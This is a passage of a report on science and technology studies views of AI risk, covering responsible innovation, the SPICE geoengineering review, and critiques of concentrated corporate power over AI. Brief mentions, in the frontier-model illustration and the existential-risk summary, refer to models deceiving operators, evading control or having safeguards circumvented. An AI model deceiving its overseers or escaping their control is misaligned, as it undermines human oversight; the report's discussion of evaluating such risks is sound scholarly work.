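# Science and technology studies on AI risk: responsible innovation and the distribution of power

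## What science and technology studies is, and how it approaches risk

Science and technology studies (STS) is the academic study of how social choices shape science and technology, and how science and technology shape society in turn. Sociologists, historians, philosophers and anthropologists have built the field since the 1960s, and many of them do close case studies of subjects such as a laboratory, a bridge, a food scare or a regulator's files. They treat a technology as sociotechnical, meaning they study the device together with the people, institutions and rules that make it work. A study of a driverless car would therefore also cover road law, the insurer, pedestrians and the firm that owns the software.

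Activists were asking similar questions when the field was young. The British Society for Social Responsibility in Science (1969–1991) pressed for openness in science policy and for attention to the health and environmental effects of new technologies, as Genus and Stirling recount in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Some STS scholars only want to explain how technical decisions are made, while others also want to change who makes them.

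### Two meanings of risk

Engineers and regulators usually define risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a plant has one chance in a thousand each year of an accident that would kill 500 people. Its expected toll is half a death a year, which a regulator can compare with the toll for another plant. The method works only if someone can estimate the probability and people agree on which harms to count.

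New technologies often offer neither. Andrew Maynard, a physicist by training who directed the Risk Innovation Lab at Arizona State University at the time, made this point in *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce threats to human survival. He said the usual definition of risk "runs out of steam really fast" under uncertainty. He preferred to think of risk as a threat to something people value, such as their health, job, religion or sense of who they are. On that definition, people have to decide what is worth protecting before anyone can measure a threat to it, and they often disagree.

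People can use this disagreement to serve their own interests. Maynard imagined a company whose drug has few side effects but is affordable only to a few rich patients. The company can truthfully call the drug low-risk, as long as nobody counts unequal access as a harm.

Jack Stilgoe, an STS scholar at University College London and the other guest, went further. He argued that technology tends to benefit the powerful even when it works exactly as its makers intended, and that calling the resulting inequality a "risk" misses this. Maynard thought the word fitted well enough, because inequality threatens something that matters to somebody. If inequality counts as a risk, a company or regulator can add it to a list of hazards to manage. Stilgoe instead saw it as a reason to decide a technology's direction through democratic debate rather than leave it to innovators alone.

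The broader definition doesn't give regulators a figure for choosing between two pesticides, because nobody can multiply a threat to identity by its probability. Multiplying harm by probability works well where there are long records of failures, as in aviation. The STS objection is strongest where the probabilities are guesses, or where the people doing the calculation have already decided, without saying so, whose losses to include.

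### Politics in made things

The design of an object may contain decisions about who gains and who loses, though few people would look for them there. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, argued this in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* His most famous case was about two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, which the New York official Robert Moses began building in the 1920s. According to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, which was Winner's source, Moses had the bridges built too low for buses so that poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, could not easily reach his new park at Jones Beach. If that is right, the bridges enforced a policy of exclusion for decades without any official having to defend it.

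The story may be wrong. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced Caro's evidence for Moses's motive to two interviews, one with Moses's engineer Sidney Shapiro and one with a planner who had measured a bridge with a yardstick. American parkways of the period barred buses and lorries anyway, with one apparent exception near Washington, and other routes led to the Long Island beaches. Engineers told Joerges that raising the bridges would have cost a lot and served no purpose. The historian Kenneth Jackson also attributes the low bridges to cost, in a 2021 Washington Post fact check excerpted in History News Network's *History of Robert Moses's Parkways*.

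The best evidence on the other side comes from Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell. In a 2017 article whose opening appears in Bunk's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, he wrote that he had never quite believed the tale. He compared the clearances of 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those of 20 bridges and overpasses on other parkways of the time. History News Network reports that Moses's were substantially lower, and Campanella concluded that Shapiro had probably told the truth. His measurements make the intention more believable, but they are much weaker evidence of the bridges' effect, since the rules already kept buses off the road. However, a later government could have repealed a rule far more cheaply than it could have rebuilt two hundred bridges.

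Winner has not withdrawn the example. In the preface to the 2020 edition of *The whale and the reactor*, he wrote that whatever one thinks of the bridges, they can prompt a search for other cases (Winner, 2020). If the story is false, the effect on his argument depends on which claim he is making. One claim is that people sometimes deliberately build a social order into an object, and Joerges points out that the bridges were the essay's only immediately plausible case of this. Winner's softer claim is that some technologies, such as nuclear power, require or favour particular political arrangements whatever their designers want. That claim carries over more easily to AI, where the cost of building the largest systems favours large organisations.

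### Acting in time, and answering for harm

If design choices matter, the best time to contest them is early, when people know least about their effects. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Society can control a technology early in its life but lacks the knowledge to justify doing so. In the words that Genus and Stirling quote, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

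Collingridge drew on the history of the motor car, among other histories, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review. In an early debate on the car in the British House of Lords (Hansard, 1908), Lord Willoughby had collected newspaper reports of 215 deaths from motor traffic in the previous year, but he most wanted Parliament to act on dust. A 1905 text in Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* had named dust as the chief cause of ill feeling against the car. Willoughby thought it impracticable to treat road surfaces, but road surfacing eventually solved the problem. The car's larger effects came decades later. Stilgoe told the Future of Life Institute that Henry Ford could not have conceived of the world his cars would help to make within fifty years, in which they had reshaped large parts of America and done catastrophic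 damage to public health.

The Lords debate also shows that the two halves of the dilemma can overlap, because interests had formed around the car before its main consequences were apparent. Lord Montagu of Beaulieu, a keen motorist, estimated that Britain had roughly 60,000 cars and 40,000 motorcycles in 1908, and he was already warning that drastic legislation would hurt "a large number of workers and a large amount of capital".

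Collingridge did not think the problem hopeless, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes. His remedies include keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate error, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite his dilemma far more often than they read these remedies. Experience since 1980 gives his optimism some support. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that rich countries have controlled new technologies fairly well where the mechanism of harm was familiar, as with air pollutants, or where engineers built precaution into the whole system, as in civil aviation. Its hard cases include technologies with diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities, a description that suits general-purpose AI. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026)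 applies the dilemma to generative AI, noting that many of the risks became apparent only after companies had deployed the systems widely.

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued in the 1980s that industrial societies are bad at assigning responsibility for harms, even when the harms are plain to everyone. He called the result organised irresponsibility. Many parties produce a harm together, each more or less within the rules, and a legal system that looks for one culprit and one cause finds nobody to hold to account.

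Beck did not use leaded petrol as an example, but it illustrates his concept. Many experts warned of the danger to health at a hearing in the United States in 1925, according to the European Environment Agency, and an equally effective alcohol additive was available. Companies chose lead anyway, and the United States exported the practice to the rest of the world. For several decades afterwards, almost all the research came from the industry or from scientists it sponsored. Meanwhile, drivers bought a legal fuel, refiners met demand, and no doctor could trace the lead in a child's blood to a particular exhaust pipe. The concept fits those decades better than it fits the original choice, which identifiable companies made after a clear warning.

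### Shared visions and public distrust

Governments and companies also make commitments based on imagined futures. Sheila Jasanoff, an STS scholar at Harvard, calls the visions behind such commitments sociotechnical imaginaries. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes her definition, which begins "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". A vision counts only if a group shares it and it has taken hold in institutions through budgets, laws and official strategies.

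In a 2022 study summarised by Oldenburg and Papyshev, Bareis and Katzenbach compared national AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive and concluded that the state must lead, though they differed over what kind of society it should aim for. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such visions become hard to abandon because they create pressure to earn returns on investments and keep promises.

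Oldenburg and Papyshev extend the concept from hoped-for futures to feared ones. They read one text each from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could wipe out humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on present harms. They conclude that all three see AI's course as predetermined. One text from each is thin evidence for that, and their own reading partly contradicts it, since they describe the Distributed AI Research Institute as treating AI as something people can reshape or refuse.

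Officials have often blamed ignorance when the public does not share their vision. STS scholars call this explanation the deficit model. It assumes that people distrust a technology because they do not understand it, and that more education will change their minds. The best-known case against it is *Misunderstood Misunderstandings* (1992), the British sociologist Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the Cumbrian hills. The government restricted the movement and sale of sheep and expected the problem to pass within weeks, but on some farms the restrictions lasted for years. Scientists had relied on their knowledge of clay soils, which bind caesium, but in the acid peat of the hills the grass could take it up and pass it to the sheep. Some of the official advice also ignored how hill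 farmers manage their flocks.

The farmers did come to distrust the experts, and Wynne argued that they had good reason to. They were judging institutions by their record, including that of the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, and more lessons in radiation physics would not have changed that record. STS scholars disagree about how far the case generalises. Harry Collins and Robert Evans replied in 2002 that the farmers were themselves experts without formal qualifications. On their reading, the episode is a reason to consult people with relevant experience, but a much weaker reason to consult the public at large.

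### How the field came to AI

STS scholars approached AI with habits they had formed studying nuclear power, genetically modified crops and nanotechnology, and the debate they joined had its own vocabulary. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. AI safety is the field of research on preventing harm from AI systems, historically with a focus on severe harm from advanced ones. AI ethics is the field of research on bias, privacy, labour, accountability and other social effects of AI. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values its designers or users intend, whether or not those are good for anyone else.

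In the 2017 podcast, an early meeting of the two communities, host Ariel Conn asked how society should handle the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual tasks, when many researchers thought it impossible or centuries away. Maynard called himself something of a cynic about such projections. He wanted early action to make the long-term dangers less likely, but he objected to spending millions on a hypothetical problem rather than on nearer ones such as algorithmic bias. Stilgoe agreed and, in an argument typical of his field, said that scientists who gather to assess a risk tend to frame it so that the solution is scientific. He told the Future of Life Institute that the answer in discussions of superintelligence was normally "more AI not less AI", which engineers would supply without involving politicians. He acknowledged that the campaign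 against autonomous weapons was different because it made those who control armed forces responsible for acting.

Stilgoe's remark explains why certain solutions appeal to certain people, but it cannot show that the danger is small. A risk may be real even when the people who describe it stand to gain from the remedy. Both men's views on how to divide money and attention also depend partly on when they gave them, at a time when Conn could describe superintelligence to them as a remote prospect.

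AI has since become a large subject within STS, to the annoyance of some in the field. In *The Cost of Staying with the Trouble* (2026), published by 4S, the field's international society, Dawn Nafus counted the presentations and other events at the society's Seattle meeting. Of the 1,389 she counted, 329 (24%) were squarely about AI. She doubts that one class of technologies deserves so much of the discipline's effort, particularly one that critics have credibly described as partly a con. Others evidently disagree, given how many chose to present on AI. The field has no official position on AI, and its scholars differ over how dangerous it is and what to do about it.

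Three positions from these disagreements matter most in the rest of this report. Responsible innovation is a way of governing research while it can still change course, through anticipation, inclusion, reflexivity and responsiveness. The critique of concentrated power is that the central danger is a few companies and states controlling AI and deciding which of its risks count. In the existential-risk view, which comes mainly from philosophers and computer scientists outside STS, sufficiently capable AI could escape human control and destroy humanity's future, whoever owns it.

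## Responsible innovation: asking what a technology is for

Three British academics, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, published the best-known framework for responsible innovation in 2013, four years before Stilgoe discussed superintelligence on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* defines it as "taking care of the future" through "collective stewardship of science and innovation in ...". Scientists already answer for honest data and manufacturers for safe products, but usually nobody answers for where a whole line of research is heading. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten wanted researchers, funders, companies and the public to share that responsibility while the research could still change.

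In *Responsible research and innovation*, Stilgoe and Guston call the ideas behind that term perennial. They say the ideas needed restating because discussion of scientists' social responsibility had fallen out of fashion.

The other widely used definition comes from René von Schomberg (2013), who worked for the European Commission but wrote *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation* in a personal capacity. He describes "a transparent, interactive process by which societal actors and innovators become mutually responsive". These groups are meant to settle whether an innovation and its products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable.

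Von Schomberg's definition grew out of a complaint that nobody has to show that a new product benefits society. Before a company can sell a product in Europe, it generally has to satisfy the state that the product works, is well made and is safe, but sales serve as the proof of its benefit to society. Governments also justify research spending in general terms. Von Schomberg cites an estimate that the European Union would gain 3.7 million jobs by 2025 if it spent 3% of its GDP on research and development, whichever technologies the money produced. He would rather judge benefits against goals that member states have agreed in the Treaty on European Union, such as environmental protection, social justice and equality between women and men.

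The treaty gives officials something firm to cite, but it also commits the Union to a highly competitive economy and doesn't rank its goals, so two ministers could quote it in support of opposite decisions. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten don't list approved goals and leave the values to the people who take part. Their version is therefore easier to use outside Europe, but it gives decision-makers less guidance.

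### What people asked in 17 public dialogues

The British framework began with questions from members of the public. From 2005, the government-funded programme Sciencewise paid for discussions between citizens, scientists and officials on subjects including stem cells, nanotechnology, geoengineering and the forensic use of DNA. In *The Future of Science Governance*, Chilvers and Macnaghten (2011) reviewed 17 of these discussions for recurring concerns.

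Participants were mostly positive about science and excited by what it might do for health and the environment, but they had doubts about how it was governed. They asked what a piece of research was for and what motivated the people doing it. The report on the nanotechnology dialogues said that "safety was a sideshow." Participants rarely trusted ministers to act in the public interest, except in medicine, and many felt that they had no say. They worried that research was moving faster than anyone could oversee it, in a direction nobody had agreed on. They also expected the poor and the ill to get less of the benefit and more of the harm.

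In the dialogue on synthetic biology, the design of new biological parts and organisms, people wanted to ask scientists why they were doing the work, what they would gain, what else it would do and how they knew they were right. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten sorted questions like these into three groups:

- **Product questions** concern consequences: how the risks and benefits will fall, what other effects may follow, how these may change, and what nobody knows or may ever know.
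- **Process questions** concern the way decisions get made: who draws up the standards, how they define and measure risk, who takes part, who is in control, and who will take responsibility if things go wrong.
- **Purpose questions** concern reasons: why researchers are doing the work, who will gain and what, whether the motives are open and in the public interest, and what the alternatives are.

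Regulators already spend most of their effort on product questions, especially physical risk. Ethics committees handle some process questions, such as whether experimental subjects have consented. The framework's main addition is to make purpose a normal subject of governance.

The dialogues are modest evidence of what the British public thought. They were small and by invitation, and Chilvers and Macnaghten report several criticisms of the method, including that it can smooth over minority views and leave participants little time to talk in their own terms. The organisers of the dialogue on industrial biotechnology assumed from the start that the public was ignorant and confused, as the deficit model does. Macnaghten also co-wrote both the review and the framework, so neither is independent support for the other. Still, participants raised the same worries in dialogues on embryos, drugs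 and databases, so the worries are unlikely to be the product of one peculiar subject.

Macnaghten and Chilvers (2014), in *The future of science governance*, interviewed forty senior people in British science policy and found that institutions' responses to the public's concerns were "highly partial". The earlier review had found that institutions took some action on inclusion but much less on purpose and speed.

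### The four dimensions

An organisation may ask all these questions and then carry on as before. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten therefore describe four capacities, or "dimensions", that it needs if the answers are to matter: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness.

**Anticipation** means asking "what if?" about the effects of research, wanted or unwanted, early enough to change course. Its methods include horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change), technology assessment and writing contrasting scenarios. Unlike prediction, it involves considering several possible futures, because the outcome depends partly on choices nobody has made yet. Predicting one future as the likely one may lead other people to start organising their money and plans around it.

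Von Schomberg's example of the Kinect shows why prediction is a poor basis for policy. Microsoft built this motion sensor for video games and did not foresee that surgeons would later use it during keyhole operations. A forecast was unlikely to name that use, but a team could have asked what would happen if strangers found new uses for a cheap sensor that tracks bodies, and considered privacy and medical safety on that basis. Anticipation requires a team to explore more than the future promised in its grant application.

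**Reflexivity** means that researchers and institutions examine their own assumptions and commitments, and accept that other people may reasonably see the issue differently. Scientists routinely criticise one another's methods, but they seldom have to defend the purpose of their work to outsiders. To encourage reflexivity, an institution can train scientists alongside other disciplines, place social scientists or ethicists in laboratories, adopt a code of conduct, or declare a moratorium to give people time to think. An institution fails at this if it hires an ethicist to check consent forms but does not let her question the project's purpose.

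**Inclusion** means involving people beyond the usual experts and interest groups, through methods such as citizens' juries, focus groups, lay members on expert committees and user-centred design. The framework takes its tests of quality from the French sociologist Michel Callon and his colleagues: how early the organisers consult people and how carefully they compose the group, how diverse the group is, and how serious and sustained the discussion becomes. Attempts at inclusion often fail these tests. *REALIGN Toolkit* (2026), a paper on responsible innovation and care robotics, describes persistent problems with late and selective public involvement and with neglect of vulnerable users.

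**Responsiveness** is the ability to change a project's shape or direction, or to stop it, when knowledge, circumstances or public values change. Governments can respond through regulation and standards, funders through reviews at set stages, and designers by treating values such as privacy as technical requirements from the beginning.

Von Schomberg reports that the Dutch electronic patient record project had cost €300 million over 15 years when the Dutch senate voted it down in 2011. Its developers had left privacy until very late, and by then it was hard to settle who owned the data or who would be responsible for mistakes. Airport body scanners turned out somewhat better. The European Parliament approved them in 2011 on condition that no passenger had to use one, that the machine showed only a representation of the body, and that nobody stored the result. Von Schomberg thinks proper assessment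 could have produced those conditions much earlier.

### The balloon that did not fly

Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten developed the framework partly through a project then under way, SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). This was a British project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming. Its scientists were studying whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, as the haze from a large volcanic eruption does. Some looked for suitable particles, others modelled the effects on climate, and a group of engineers worked on how to get the particles up there.

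In the autumn of 2011, the engineers planned a field test in which they would raise a balloon on a one-kilometre hose over a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump water up to it. They hoped to learn how the balloon and its tether would move in the wind, as a step towards a design about twenty kilometres high. The water could not have affected the climate.

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of the project's public funders, saw that a harmless test of a very contentious technology might still need special treatment. It made the money for the flight depend on a stage-gate, a review that a project has to pass before its next phase can begin. Manufacturers use stage-gates to decide whether a new product is worth further investment. In this case the panel, with Macnaghten in the chair, applied five criteria:

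1. The team has identified and managed the risks of the test, and they are acceptable.
2. The test complies with the relevant regulations.
3. The team has a plan to communicate clearly what the project is and what it is for.
4. The team has described possible applications and impacts, and has arranged to keep them under review.
5. The team has found ways to understand the views of the public and of interested groups.

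When the panel met in June 2011, it was satisfied on safety and regulation but wanted more work on the other three criteria before the balloon could go up. In September, as news of the test spread and environmental groups campaigned against it, the research councils postponed the flight to allow time for more engagement.

Then it emerged that, before the research began, people connected with the project had applied for a patent on technology for delivering the particles. The project was supposed to be exploring a possible public good, so the application raised the question of who stood to gain. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, announced that the test would not go ahead. His reasons included the patent application and the lack of agreed rules for geoengineering research. The laboratory work and modelling continued.

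The balloon would probably have flown under a conventional assessment of physical risk. The review gave questions about purpose the same weight as questions about safety, and the team had to take them seriously because a funder controlled the money. It is harder to say how much the review contributed to the outcome. The panel asked for more work, the councils ordered a delay, and the scientists cancelled the test after the patent and the protests had changed the situation. The researchers who developed the framework had also taken part in the process they were assessing.

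### From a framework to a funder's policy

EPSRC later turned the four dimensions into memorable instructions for its researchers: anticipate, reflect, engage and act. "Engage" corresponds to inclusion and "act" to responsiveness. The policy is still in force, and UKRI, the public body that includes EPSRC, last updated the policy's page in January 2026. EPSRC tells researchers to explore possible impacts without trying to predict them, reflect on their motives and the implications of their work, open both to wider debate, and use what they learn to influence the direction of the research.

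The council also expects researchers to report any concerns or dilemmas the process raises, and universities to support them. In return, it offers to pay for work on responsible innovation as part of a research grant, and to alert government to new issues. It says it does not want to be prescriptive. It may require the approach in some fields, but it accepts that detailed consideration may be "premature or even unwarranted" in others.

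This is much gentler than what happened to SPICE, because the policy has no equivalent of the five criteria and no penalty for researchers who reflect and then change nothing. Its firmest requirement is probably training, which is mandatory for doctoral students in EPSRC's training centres, according to the University of Glasgow's *Responsible Innovation*. *The EPSRC's responsible innovation framework*, a pilot project that surveyed and interviewed researchers funded by the council, started from the observation that hardly anyone had checked whether the training alters what students later design.

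### An illustration: releasing a frontier AI model

A hypothetical company is about to release a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, as an assistant that writes software, answers customers and drafts reports. Its staff and some outside testers have run a standard safety evaluation. They have checked whether the model could help someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, how easily users can get round its safeguards, and whether it deceives its operators or evades their control.

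| Kind | Question for the company | Does the safety evaluation answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Product | What effects could the model have, and how might they change? | Partly. It covers the severe harms on the test list, but not effects on jobs, schools or public debate. |
| Product | Who will get the benefits, and who will bear the risks? | Unasked |
| Product | What does nobody know, and what may nobody ever know? | Partly, if the testers report the limits of their tests. |
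| Process | Who decides which risks count, and how to measure them? | Unasked. The testers work from a list that somebody has already chosen. |
| Process | Who takes part in the decision to release, and who controls it? | Unasked |
| Process | Who will take responsibility if things go wrong? | Unasked |
| Process | How does the company know that it is right? | Partly, if outsiders can repeat the tests. |
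| Purpose | Why is the company doing this, and is it open about its reasons? | Unasked |
| Purpose | Who will gain, and what? | Unasked |
| Purpose | What are the alternatives? | Unasked |

"Unasked" here means that the evaluation does not cover these questions. The same company may address some of them elsewhere, for instance in a study of the model's economic effects.

Even if the model passes every test, the remaining questions could change the release. If the managers were asked why the launch has to be this month, they might admit that a rival has announced a launch for next month. If they were asked about alternatives, they might see that they could sell the programming tool alone, or offer the full assistant to a few hundred customers first and publish what happens. If they were asked who bears the risks, they would have to mention the call-centre workers whose employers plan to buy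 the product, and those workers have had no part in the decision.

Technical tests would still be needed even if a company had good answers to these questions. A company with good aims that had consulted widely and listened well could still release a model that helps somebody build a weapon, and only a technical test is likely to reveal this. Test results are also easier to check than a company's stated purposes, because a tester who finds a dangerous ability can show it to a sceptic, while outsiders may be unable to confirm what a company says about its aims.

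### Objections and replies

Stilgoe now holds a senior post in UKRI's Responsible AI programme, and the University of Edinburgh's *Implications and inferences* (2026) announces his keynote lecture of 17 February 2026 on "rethinking responsible innovation in AI". For years, critics, many of them in STS, have given reasons to rethink the framework.

The oldest complaint about responsible innovation is that the idea is vague. Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues (2013), who helped develop it, acknowledged in *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* that the term "lacks definition and clarity, both in concept and practice". Ten years of scholarship did not narrow it down. In *Responsible innovation scholarship*, Fisher, Smolka and colleagues (2024) reviewed slightly more than 300 articles from the field's journal and listed a sample of the concepts and approaches in them. The list has more than sixty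 entries, from the precautionary principle and "slow innovation" to corporate social responsibility.

Fisher and his co-authors defend this variety because they want a space in which scholars can compare rival proposals. That is sensible for a journal but less helpful to a regulator, since a company can adopt the least demanding item on the list and still use the name. SPICE is a better answer to the complaint, because there the general questions became five criteria that a project could fail. A funder, rather than the framework itself, made those criteria binding by attaching them to a payment.

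A more serious difficulty is that the framework works best when somebody can stop the project. A research council can withhold a grant, but a company that pays for its own AI research has no such funder. If the company holds back, a competitor may sell much the same thing to its customers a few weeks later, in which case the company loses sales and the public still gets the technology.

Von Schomberg replies that restraint can benefit a company. He contrasts two companies that tried to sell genetically modified crops in Europe. Monsanto introduced modified soya in the mid-1990s as a fait accompli, met fierce opposition, and still had a reputation as the "bad guy" when he was writing. BASF held long consultations with campaigners, and in January 2012 it gave up plans to market a modified potato that it already had permission to grow. He believes this improved BASF's reputation. But BASF was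 leaving a market in which the public and several governments were already hostile, so its decision is weak evidence of what a company would do when customers are eager and rivals are close behind.

A law that applied to every competitor would remove the penalty for holding back. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten list regulation among the methods of responsiveness but do not explain how to win the political fight for it. *It takes two to tango* (2023), by Lucien von Schomberg and Vincent Blok, attributes the problem to an ambiguity between private and public interests. The paper distinguishes a weak form of responsible innovation, which governs innovation as a technical and economic activity, from a strong form, which would treat innovation as political in the first place. A company can practise the weak form by asking how to bring a product to market responsibly. The strong form would presumably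 have to allow the company to conclude that it should not market the product at all, however well it might sell.

Some STS scholars think this neglect of politics has made responsible innovation useful to the institutions it set out to change. The argument goes back at least to a 2014 article by Michiel van Oudheusden, which Fisher and his co-authors cite for showing how little attention such frameworks pay to politics. Doezema and Frahm (2023) develop it most fully in *The new spirit of technoscience*. They start from the French sociologists Luc Boltanski and Eve Chiapello's theory that capitalism survives partly by absorbing its critics' complaints and turning them into new justifications for itself.

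Doezema and Frahm see the same thing happening in science policy. STS scholars complained for decades that experts were making decisions for everyone else. Governments and international bodies then adopted public engagement and ethics committees, which Doezema and Frahm call a "social fix", by analogy with the technological fix. Innovation now appeared to have public approval, which gave it a new justification, and few people kept asking whether science and technology should be the main route to human wellbeing.

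They illustrate this from their own fieldwork. In an international project to study all of the world's species, scientific leaders valued an ethics committee as a way to show "that you're being ethical". In the European Union, officials presented ethical guidelines for AI as essential to a single digital market. They say their essay is not mainly meant to prove the historical change. They also note that the EU has since played down the label "responsible research and innovation" in its funding, while keeping many of its themes, such as ethics, open science and citizen science.

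Von Schomberg's cases give Doezema and Frahm's argument some support. He calls the Dutch patient record irresponsible largely because the money was lost, and the launch of modified soya irresponsible because the rest of the industry had to pay for it. If that is the test, early engagement with the public is chiefly a way of getting products accepted. The SPICE case counts against the argument, because public questioning helped prevent a test. Doezema and Frahm also do not show that the same institutions would have behaved better if nobody had offered them a framework.

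Lucien von Schomberg returned to the problem with two colleagues in *Critique in, for, with, and of responsible innovation* (Smolka, Doezema and Von Schomberg, 2024), the introduction to a collection of fourteen contributions. They describe a "double bind" in which scholars are supposed to challenge powerful institutions while working inside them and on their terms. They suspect that responsible innovation's success has weakened its criticism, now that international organisations promote it and technology companies use it to satisfy their customers.

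Other STS scholars blame the critics. Haugland and Myklebust, in *Commitment Issues in STS*, argue that their colleagues have caricatured research on innovation as mechanical and unreflective, and that this attitude may hinder them when they try to work with policymakers. The warning is fair, because a scholar who treats every adoption of an idea as proof that the powerful have neutralized it could never count a policy as a success. A better test is whether the idea changed a particular decision, which requires someone to identify that decision.

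AI strengthens the objection about speed more than any other. *Are permissionless innovation and responsible innovation compatible* (2017) compares responsible innovation with permissionless innovation, the view that people should be free to try new technologies without asking first. Its supporters fear that officials will delay useful products because of harms that never arrive. With AI, a further problem is that a company may replace a model before a panel has finished discussing it. Eleven months passed between the SPICE review and the cancellation of the flight, which may be long enough for such a replacement.

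One reply is that skipping the discussion can cause a longer delay. After Monsanto's soya reached Rotterdam in 1996, Europe entered an unofficial moratorium on modified crops, and von Schomberg counts only two authorisations for cultivation, in 1998 and 2010. But opponents could block those crops because each one needed official approval. A company can release an AI model to millions of people within days, in most places without needing approval, so public anger is less likely to slow it down.

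Doing the slow work in advance is more promising. The SPICE panel already had its criteria when it met. A government or a group of companies could likewise spend a year working with the public to set conditions for any model with certain abilities, then check each release against them in a few weeks. They would have to revise the conditions as models changed, and somebody would still need the authority to refuse a release.

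## The critique of concentrated power: who controls AI and who defines its risks

Any condition on releasing an AI model needs someone with the power to enforce it. The critics in this section think the wrong people already hold that power, because the companies that build the largest systems also own most of what an outsider would need to check them, refuse them or build an alternative. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that campaigns against the industry's dominance, has made this case at greatest length. In its survey of the industry, *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue that AI is above all a way of concentrating power in a few technology companies. They care more about whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society than whether ChatGPT is useful, and they would object to that power even if the technology worked well.

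Critics describe a self-reinforcing cycle. The companies with the most computing power train the most capable models. They also hire many of the researchers who might have studied those models from outside, and their staff explain the dangers to governments. Governments that accept this explanation tend to choose remedies that the same companies are best placed to supply, which makes those companies more powerful.

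Three kinds of power sustain this cycle. Material power is control of the chips, data, cloud services, capital and labour used to make AI. Research power is influence over what scientists study. Discursive power is the ability to set the terms of a debate, including what counts as a risk.

### Material power

The chips that run large models cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeds supply, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also found that Chinese companies held just over 5%, less than any one of the biggest American owners.

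To compare different chips, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak number of calculations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. The measure doesn't account for how well the chips are used, and the data come from company disclosures and analysts' estimates, which miss some owners. A difference of a point or two could easily be noise, but a rise of eight points in less than two years is less likely to be.

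The companies best known for AI mostly rent their computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI separately estimates that OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably used less than half. Google and Meta use some of the rest to choose the adverts and posts people see.

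Cloud companies benefit in several ways from the AI developers that rent their computing power. Microsoft has backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have backed Anthropic, so part of what a cloud company invests can return to it as cloud fees. The cloud company can also sell the developer's models to its own customers while developing rival ones. The AI Now Institute concludes that a new company may enter the market but cannot grow without the firms it hopes to displace. It points to the American government's antitrust case over Google's search monopoly. When the government asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it, presumably because even an excellent model needs a way to reach users.

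AI Now counted the cases against Google and Meta as major legal wins, but later rulings disappointed campaigners. In September 2025 the judge in the Google case declined to order the sale of Chrome, and two months later another judge ruled for Meta.

The cost of competing is also rising. Large technology companies had committed nearly $2 trillion to AI hardware and memory by August 2026, according to *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026). Klein (2026) calculates in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that American spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings reached 2.5% of national output in the third quarter of 2026, roughly double the 2009–2024 average. Klein also sees the AI labs becoming large owners of infrastructure. OpenAI and Anthropic would then no longer depend on the companies that rent them infrastructure,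 but the public would have no more say over AI than before.

A crash might not reduce this concentration of power either. AI Now called the AI boom a bubble in 2025, but Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like those of the railways could let the dominant firms absorb their weakened rivals. Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, wants regulators to act before that happens.

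The data and labour behind AI come largely from people who own none of the result. Companies build translation systems from text supplied by a language's speakers, usually without their consent and without paying them, as Timnit Gebru complains in a review of the first two years of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which she founded. Other people label data and moderate content. Employers then use the finished systems to schedule, monitor and sometimes replace their staff. The AI Now Institute says that AI is "predominantly used on us, not by us", and its examples include automated decisions in hiring, banking and immigration enforcement that people cannot easily see or contest.

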